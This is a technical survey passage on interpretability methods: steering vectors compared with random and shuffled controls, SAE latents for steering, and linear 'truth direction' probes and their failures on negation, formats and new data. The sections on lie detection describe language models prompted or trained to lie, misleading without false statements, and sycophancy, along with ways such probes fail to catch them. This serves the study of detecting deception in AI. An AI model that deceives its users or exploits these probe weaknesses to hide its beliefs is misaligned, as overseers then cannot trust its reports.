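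## Steering vectors compared with random and shuffled directions

Steering, like patching, needs a null baseline. When adding a "sycophancy vector" increases how much a model flatters its users, researchers compare that effect with the effects of random vectors and vectors made from shuffled labels.

### Building the vectors

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, made these comparisons for contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common way to build steering vectors. CAA starts from pairs of texts with the same question and opposite answers. For sycophancy, one answer goes along with the user's opinion and the other does not. If **h**ᵢ⁺ and **h**ᵢ⁻ are the model's activations at the two answers of pair *i*, the vector is their average difference:

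$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{h}_i^{+} - \mathbf{h}_i^{-}\right)$$

Raj built vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using between 204 and 900 pairs for each vector. To measure a behaviour, Raj allowed the model only two answers and took the probability it gave to the one showing the behaviour.

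For each vector, Raj used validation questions to choose a layer and then the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on three general benchmarks by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. This gave 109 different interventions, some meant to increase a behaviour and some to reduce it. On new questions, these interventions moved the probability in the intended direction by 0.124 on average (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144).

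### Three controls

Raj compared each intervention with 20 vectors of each of three kinds, including random directions and shuffled vectors. The random directions have the same length as the original vector and test whether any vector of that length would have the same effect. To make each shuffled vector, Raj swapped the two answers in each pair with probability one half before averaging, then rescaled the result to the original length. The shuffled vectors test whether the questions and the averaging procedure produce a vector that steers the model even when the labels carry no information.

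The last control also uses random directions, to test whether any equally disruptive vector would have the same effect as the real one. A model can be much more sensitive to one direction than another, so vectors of equal length can disrupt it by very different amounts. Raj therefore adjusted the strength of each random direction until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. Raj measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

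| Control | Average effect of the control vectors | Interventions above the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Random, same disruption | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |

The averages in the middle column can understate the controls' effects. Suppose that any disruption made a model 5 points more sycophantic. A control would then gain 5 points where the aim was more sycophancy and lose 5 where the aim was less, so the average could be zero. Separate averages for the two aims would reveal the shift. The last column avoids the problem by comparing each intervention with its own controls.

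### What 20 controls can show

The p-value for such a comparison is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

where *B* is the number of controls and *k* is the number that do at least as well as the real vector. If the real vector were just another draw from the same distribution, each of the *B* + 1 vectors would be equally likely to come first. Beating all 20 controls therefore gives p = 1/21, or about 0.048, however large the margin. If one control does as well, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

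An intervention can exceed the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls without exceeding all of them, because the usual formula puts that percentile about halfway between the largest and second-largest values. Raj therefore treats these counts as descriptive, not as significance tests. To reach p = 0.05 for one intervention after a Bonferroni correction for 109 tests, a researcher would need at least 2,179 controls for that intervention.

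The data are good evidence that CAA vectors usually steer better than these controls, but weak evidence about any particular vector. If the real vectors were no better than their controls, about 10 of the 109 interventions would beat at least 19 of their 20 controls by chance, and far more did. However, the interventions are not independent, because they use only 28 vectors, one per behaviour and model, at various strengths and with either sign.

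### Why shuffled vectors are hard to beat

The real steering vectors did worst against the shuffled ones. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a CAA vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B against 320 random directions and 320 shuffled vectors, all matched for disruption. The real vector changed the logit difference between two answers by 4.23. None of the random directions did as well, but four shuffled vectors did better, which gives p = 5/321, or 0.016. The threshold set in advance was 0.01, so the vector failed the comparison with shuffled vectors.

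Those four shuffled vectors had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real one. About a quarter of all the shuffled vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5. The random directions had cosines close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.014.

As an extreme case, suppose the difference between the two activations is the same vector **d** in all 128 pairs. Swapping 58 of the pairs leaves 70 copies of **d** and 58 of −**d**, so the average is (12/128)**d**. Rescaling the average to the original length gives **d** again. Any other uneven split also gives **d** or −**d** after rescaling.

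Real differences vary from pair to pair. If **d**ᵢ is the difference for pair *i* and **u** is the real vector scaled to length one, the standard deviation of the cosines is roughly

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{u})^2}{\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert^2}}$$

*A* is large when most of a typical difference lies along the real vector. Using more pairs does not solve the problem, because a shuffled vector's component along **u** and its total length both shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, so their ratio stays the same. For the Qwen vector, *A* was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Luo and colleagues found standard deviations from 0.44 to 0.92 in simulations for 21 combinations of model, dataset and layer.

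Shuffled vectors are as likely to point against the real vector as along it, so their average effect can be near zero even when many of them steer strongly. This probably happened in Raj's experiment, where the shuffled vectors had an average effect of 0.001 but 30 real vectors failed to exceed the 97.5th percentile. Raj says shuffling destroys the semantic alignment, which is too strong a claim if much of the original direction remains.

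Luo and colleagues stress that the overlap does not invalidate the p-value, but it does limit what the comparison can distinguish. They recommend publishing the cosines, which can be computed without running the model again. Researchers can also swap exactly half of the pairs, which cancels whatever all the pairs have in common. Luo and colleagues did this within blocks of 16 pairs in a separate experiment, where vectors for switching from English to French passed every comparison in a strict set of controls in both models tested.

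Luo and colleagues also found that directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect on average. Random directions are nearly all at right angles to the real vector, so beating them does not show that it is the only vector that steers the behaviour, or even that it works much better than directions somewhat similar to it.

### Random directions with effects of their own

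In the same experiment, the random directions produced, on average, 26.5% of the real vector's effect, so comparing a steered model only with an unsteered one can be misleading.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, found a clear example. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters. They then steered OLMo-3.1-32B along the probe's direction while it wrote 100 stories per condition, and measured the share of such social events. These are the changes in percentage points, compared with no steering, at the two highest strengths:

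| Strength | Towards social events | Away from social events | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 (95% interval −11.2 to −1.9) |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 (95% interval −12.9 to −2.7) |

The probe's direction clearly did better than a single control, a random direction of the same length at right angles to it. At strength 16, the random direction produced about a quarter of the drop that the researchers got by steering away from social events. Measured against the random direction, that drop shrinks to 17.8 points, while the effect of steering towards social events grows to 23.7.

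But this was only one random direction, so *B* = 1 and the p-value formula cannot give a value below 1/2. The 100 stories make the estimate of this direction's effect fairly precise, but they don't show how much the effect would vary across other random directions. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Reversing a vector's sign is another useful check, because general disruption should tend to push the behaviour the same way for both signs. The effect reversed in OLMo, but in Gemma 4 31B both signs reduced social events at strength 8, by 12 and 14 points, and most of the stories had broken down. A probe had predicted social events about as well in Gemma as in OLMo, so a direction that predicts a behaviour well may still fail to steer it.

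Raj found something similar when models wrote full answers instead of choosing between two. On a scale from 0 to 4, a language model rated the hallucination in unsteered answers at 1.86. Steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the rating to about 2.08. The simplest explanation is that steering in either direction generally disrupted the models. For sycophancy, the ratings were in the expected order: 1.35 when steering away from it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steering towards it.

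### Effects of something other than the named concept

None of these controls separates the effect of a concept from the effect of whatever else varies with it in the training pairs. Shuffling the labels removes their association with both. For example, a vector meant to reduce sycophancy might outperform the controls just by making the model contradict its users.

Luo and colleagues tested a steering vector on 64 science facts, each in one version where the user is wrong and one where the user is right. Across two models and two scoring methods, the vector improved scores in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered them in three when the user was right. Testing only mistaken users would have made all four look like successes. The result also depended on the measure. When people rated free-text answers, DeepSeek-V2-Lite stated the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage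 points more often, without a clear loss for users who were right.

The wording of the prompt pairs can also add a surface cue to the vector. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) built an "analogy vector" from prompts such as "Explain [concept] using an analogy" and "Explain [concept] technically". In Gemma 2 9B, adding it to neutral prompts raised a combined quality score from 3.22 to 3.94 on a 1–5 scale, while random vectors of equal length left the score at about 3.22. But the word "Imagine" accounted for about 10% of the vector's length, and adding the vector at high strengths made the output collapse until Xu removed that component.

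The paired prompts differ in what they request, so the vector may carry an instruction to use an analogy instead of a general ability to draw one. That would fit Xu's finding that a vector built the same way in the base version of Gemma 2 has little effect when added to that model. Xu attributes this to the base model's lack of exposure to instructions. Building the vector from ordinary texts with and without analogies would help separate the style from the request.

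### Latents that detect and latents that produce

Researchers often choose an SAE latent for steering by looking at the texts that activate it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature activated on mentions of the bridge, and steering with it made the model mention the bridge, but many latents only respond to a concept or only steer the model toward it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the input and output roles of 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each latent, they found the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would most promote if the model turned it directly into output. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest firings that occur on these tokens. For the output score, they strongly activated the latent after the words "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the best-ranked of the 20 tokens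 rose, with a small adjustment for its rank.

In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and few latents scored high on both. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write about hair. A latent in layer 8 that fired on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

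The second example still shows an effect on the model. If a latent signals to later layers that the last word was "primary", "school" is a sensible continuation. A latent that detects a word need not make the model write that word. The output score can miss this kind of effect because it counts only a latent's own 20 tokens. Latents that work through later layers can score near zero and still matter, which may be why many in the middle layers score low on both measures.

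Choosing latents by output score improves steering. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, but that compares their results with scores published earlier by the benchmark's creators. In their own runs, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (1.9 times as high) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (1.2 times as high). Filtering also removes concepts whose latents fall below the threshold, so these averages are not directly comparable with those of methods tested on every concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it.

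### Control and representation

Joshi and colleagues argue that a steering vector is still only a means of control even if it outperforms thousands of random and shuffled vectors, reverses its effect when its sign is flipped, and changes only the intended behaviour. If adding a vector makes a model refuse requests, we can conclude that this intervention changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not that the vector is the model's own refusal variable or that it would work against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals). The vector may mix several concepts or act through a shortcut that the model does not normally use, and other vectors may work just as well.

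Better controls cannot settle this, because they measure how sensitive the output is to a direction, and the output can be very sensitive to a direction the network doesn't use. In the toy network that outputs *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, adding 1 to the dormant unit *h*₂ raises the output by 2, which is more than about 95% of random directions of the same length would raise it. Adding 1 to *h*₃, which carries the answer, raises the output by 1, which is more than only about 72% of them would.

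Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the vector works on other kinds of data and that its effect is confined to a limited part of the activation space. Ideally, they would also want evidence that it interacts with the model's other computations as the proposed variable should. The first requirement is hard to meet because some vectors reverse their effect on new questions.

It would also help to test the direction's role in the model's behavior without steering. For a sycophancy vector, researchers could check whether activations along it are higher when a model gives in to a mistaken user than when it corrects one, with prompts matched for wording. They could then ablate the direction and see whether the model gives in less often. A dormant direction like *h*₂ would fail both tests, because activations along it do not vary on ordinary inputs and removing it changes nothing. A direction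 that passed could still be only a correlate of sycophancy, and self-repair could hide the effect of ablating a direction that the model does use.

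## Truth directions on new topics, formats and answers

Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that a direction works on other kinds of data. Researchers have collected a good deal of this evidence for a direction that supposedly separates true statements from false ones. If language models have such a direction, it could be used to detect when a model represents the right answer internally but gives a wrong one.

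In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple factual statements linearly. Probes trained on one set of statements also worked on others. Marks and Tegmark then intervened on a model's activations to make it treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. The directions with the most causal effect came from simply taking the difference between the average activations on true and false statements.

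Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one reason such a direction might form. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, a model can better predict the next words when it can tell whether the text so far is true. Their one-layer toy transformer first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false.

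### Statements with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two earlier probing methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that the probes failed to generalise in very basic ways. For example, probes trained on affirmative statements such as "Paris is in France" failed on negated ones such as "Paris is not in Italy".

Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, the activation is

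$$\mathbf{x} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \tau\,\mathbf{t}_G + \tau p\,\mathbf{t}_P$$

where **μ** is an average activation. The general direction **t**_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction **t**_P does so only for affirmative statements and points the other way for negated ones.

On affirmative statements alone, the two directions cannot be told apart, and the difference between true and false lies along **t**_G + **t**_P. If **t**_G and **t**_P are at right angles, the reading of a negated statement along this sum, leaving out the constant from **μ**, is

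$$\tau\,(\mathbf{t}_G - \mathbf{t}_P)\cdot(\mathbf{t}_G + \mathbf{t}_P) = \tau\left(\lVert \mathbf{t}_G \rVert^2 - \lVert \mathbf{t}_P \rVert^2\right)$$

If **t**_G has length 1 and **t**_P has length 2, the probe scores true and false affirmative statements 5 and −5, but true and false negated statements −3 and 3. It therefore classifies all the affirmative statements correctly and all the negated ones incorrectly. Adding an equal number of negated statements to the training data solves the problem, because **t**_P cancels out of the average difference and leaves only **t**_G. Bürger and colleagues report that a classifier based on this idea is 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies.

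A complete reversal does occur in real models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, the same probes scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and did well only in the middle layers. Early layers may represent little more than the association between "Paris" and "France", which would make "Paris is not in France" look true.

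*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. However, it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, a threshold that even a nearly useless probe can pass.

### Different kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on several kinds of truth and lying and tested each probe on the others. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on, and the probes for the five types of truth in the FLEED dataset also transferred well to one another. But probes trained on sycophantic answers failed on FLEED, and a probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying scored only about 0.28 there, so it tended to rank falsehoods above truths.

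A probe trained on all the kinds at once did well on all of them. The paper concludes from this that a domain-general truth direction exists. One direction does work for every kind, but the network may not have a shared representation of truth. If five kinds of truth had five directions at right angles to each other, the sum of the five would have a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with each. That could be enough to separate true from false in all five. Training on all kinds but one and testing on the one left out would test generality better.

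Probes also transferred much better between sycophancy and the FLEED types in base models than in chat models, so a probe that works on a base model needs retesting on the chat version.

Testing a probe on new topics is a weak test if everything else stays the same. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) transferred perfectly to the other two, with an AUROC of 1. Each subject had only 12 facts, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template that all the lies shared. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) changes the format and reports that a probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly in chats.

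### From truth to lies

To detect lies, a probe has to separate what a model takes to be true from what it outputs. The two always match in training data that contains only honest answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this perfect aliasing and compares it to the problem with negation. The probe may learn a mixture of "true" and "the answer the instructions call for". When the instructions call for a lie, the second part reverses and can push the probe's score below chance, even if the model still represents the truth. The paper recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts where labelled examples exist.

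Training a probe only on lies creates a different shortcut. If a question has two options and the model is lying, the right answer is always the one it did not give. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a probe could score 0.985 by reading the model's output and reversing it. The probe fell to chance when it was trained on honest answers and tested on trials where the model concealed what it knew. Using more than two options also blocks the shortcut, because ruling out one option no longer identifies the right one.

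The broadest of these tests, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), covered 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. It compared two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a language model that judged the written chain of thought. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to state the opposite of what they believed, the probes and the probability classifier did much worse. The judge remained fairly good, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because the researchers had used the chain of thought to verify what these models believed. Success on prompted lies is therefore weak evidence that a probe would catch a model that had learned to lie in training.

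Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead without stating anything false.

### When the wrong answer is likelier

A direction for correctness is also easy to confuse with one for probability, because a good model gives the correct answer the highest probability on most benchmark questions. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at questions where the correct answer is not the most likely one. They define an answer's basin as all the continuations that lead to it, and its mass as their total probability. For example, many different solutions to a sum may end in "12", and the mass of "12" is their combined probability.

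Their steering experiment used the base version of Gemma 3 4B and two benchmarks, BBQ for social bias and SafetyBench for safety. For each benchmark, they built a vector from the average difference between the activations on correct and wrong answers, using only questions where the correct answer was already likelier. Adding this vector shifted the model's preference further towards the correct answer on questions where that answer started out likelier, but towards the wrong answer on questions where the wrong one did.

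The equation for negated statements helps explain this. Let **c** be the difference between correct and wrong answers that are equally likely, and **m** the difference between likelier and less likely answers. The vector is then **c** + **m** for questions where the correct answer is likelier, and **c** − **m** for questions where it is less likely. Yu and colleagues found that the vectors from these two groups pointed in nearly opposite directions in a two-dimensional projection, as they would if **m** were much longer than **c**. But the projection keeps only the two directions of greatest variation, so it could leave out a small **c**. Averaging the two vectors cancels **m**, so one could test whether steering with the average favours correct answers in both groups.

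Yu and colleagues trained some probes on pairs where the correct answer was more likely than the incorrect one, and others on pairs where it was less likely. They always labelled the correct answer as positive. They compared both kinds of probe with a baseline that picks the answer whose tokens have the highest average log-probability. In all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets, the first kind of probe chose the correct answer more often than the baseline, and the second kind chose it less often.

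They also trained probes to pick the likelier of two wrong answers. These probes never saw a correct answer in training, yet they often picked it on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions:

| Model | Baseline | Probe trained only on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65% | 83% |

The size of the gain is partly due to the baseline, which scores each answer without showing the model the other options, whereas the probes' training labels came from the model's preferences when it could see all of them. Still, the results show that a probe can look like a correctness probe without being trained on correctness labels.

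Likelihood may not fully explain the probes' choices. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a probe trained on pairs where the wrong answer was likelier chose a correct solution for 71% of the test questions, compared with 79% for the other kind of probe. If it had learned only to prefer unlikely answers, it should usually have chosen a rare wrong one. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a randomly chosen solution would have been correct.

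These results are a strong reason not to call such a direction "correctness", "safety" or "lack of bias" just because researchers used those labels to find it. But they do not rule out a direction for what the model represents as true. A model may give a wrong answer the highest probability because it represents that answer as true, and a direction for what it represents as true would then favour that answer too. To tell whether a direction tracks this or probability, researchers need cases where the model represents the correct answer as true but is more likely to output a different one. Lies are such cases, and the probes did much worse on Cooney's models trained to lie.

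### Vectors that include the format

A vector can also encode the format of the prompts used to build it. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms, in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation ("hot → cold, big → small") for the model to continue. The three prompt formats were English, another language such as French, and English multiple choice.

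**Function vectors** and **concept vectors** are both sums of the outputs of a few attention heads. Function vectors use the heads that did most, in activation patching, to restore the right answer when the examples in the prompt were scrambled. Concept vectors use the heads whose outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format. The two methods picked different heads, with no overlap among the top five in any model.

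Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. The invariance of concept vectors is partly built in, because the researchers chose heads for their similarity across the same three formats used in the test. Choosing the heads on two formats and testing them on the third would avoid this.

The steering results are more independent evidence. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed examples of one relation with examples of English-to-French translation, then tried to steer the model towards the first relation. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally began a French translation, and "sweet" had a probability of only 2%. Antonym vectors raised the following tokens most, in percentage points:

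| Format used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". So the function vector from French prompts carried the language as well as the relation, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly carried the punctuation.

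Across relations and models, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller effects that were more consistent across formats. A researcher who ranked heads only by causal effect would therefore miss the more general representation. The name latents in GPT-2 small kept firing on reworded sentences but lost much of their effect.

### Do sparse autoencoders help?

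SAEs have not made classifiers more robust in practice, although a classifier could use the truth latent and ignore the others if an SAE gave truth, likelihood and format separate latents. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with linear probes trained directly on activations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the linear probes did better on data that differed from the training data.

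Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that linear probes are not good enough either, because under superposition a probe can be perfect on familiar combinations of concepts and fail on new ones. Suppose three concepts have directions **w**₁, **w**₂ and **w**₃ that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so they add up to zero. At most two concepts are present at a time, with strengths *z* between 0 and 1, and the probe has to detect whether *z*₁ is above 0.5. In the training data, concept 2 appears with concept 1 or with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 never appear together.

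A probe can solve the training task with a direction **r** for which **r**·**w**₁ = 1 and **r**·**w**₂ = 0. Because the three directions add up to zero, **r**·**w**₃ must be −1, and the probe's reading is

$$\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x} = z_1 - z_3$$

In training, *z*₃ is zero whenever concept 1 is present, so a threshold of 0.5 is always right. On the new combination, *z*₁ = 0.8 and *z*₃ = 0.6 give a reading of 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the probe misses concept 1. If the strengths are uniformly distributed, accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%.

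The information is still there, because only one pair of non-negative strengths can produce a given point between **w**₁ and **w**₃. Finding that pair requires a nonlinear method, such as sparse coding. Like an SAE, sparse coding describes each activation with a few directions from a dictionary, but it searches for the best combination separately for each input instead of using a trained encoder.

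In experiments with artificial data, sparse coding with the true directions was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the directions, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for linear probes, but it was less accurate than the probes with more concepts. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over probing the activations directly.

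Replacing the SAE's encoder with sparse coding did not help much, because many of the decoder directions were wrong. Korznikov and colleagues likewise found that most SAE designs recovered known features poorly. More training data greatly improved sparse coding but did not close the gap for SAEs.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also repeated the text-classification test on real activations, averaging over eight datasets:

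| Model | Linear probe on activations | SAE latents | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.2% | 92.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.6% | 94.6% | 95.8% |

Sparse coding beats the linear probe by at most 0.2 points. The test texts also came from the same datasets as the training texts, so this experiment cannot show whether sparse coding handles new combinations of concepts in a language model. Nobody has yet built a public benchmark that tests this.

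Another approach is to adapt an existing SAE to the new data. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the decoder directions using about 2,000 unlabelled activations and leaves the encoder unchanged. The paper measures how much a model's prediction loss changes when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. On prompts designed to induce hallucinations, the method reduced this change from 0.041 to 0.002 in GPT-2 small, but only from 0.065 to 0.060 in Llama 3.1 8B. Because the encoder stays the same, a latent that fires on the wrong texts will still do so.

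### Simplified models that fail on new data

An explanation of a network usually keeps a few important directions and ignores the rest. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network simplified this way still behaves like the original on new data. They trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets in strings such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep.

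An attention head selects which earlier tokens to use by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. Friedman and colleagues reduced the queries and keys in a network's second layer to their few strongest directions. With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Anyone relying on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

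A different simplification, which made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token, had the opposite problem. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified model did slightly better, so matching the original on one test of generalisation did not guarantee matching it on another.

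The gap also appeared in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, which seems to copy such names, reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages.

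Friedman and colleagues suggest that some directions vary little on familiar data but matter on new data. A method that keeps only the directions that vary most on familiar data will drop them. Choosing directions using more diverse data might help, but not if the important ones still vary little in that data.
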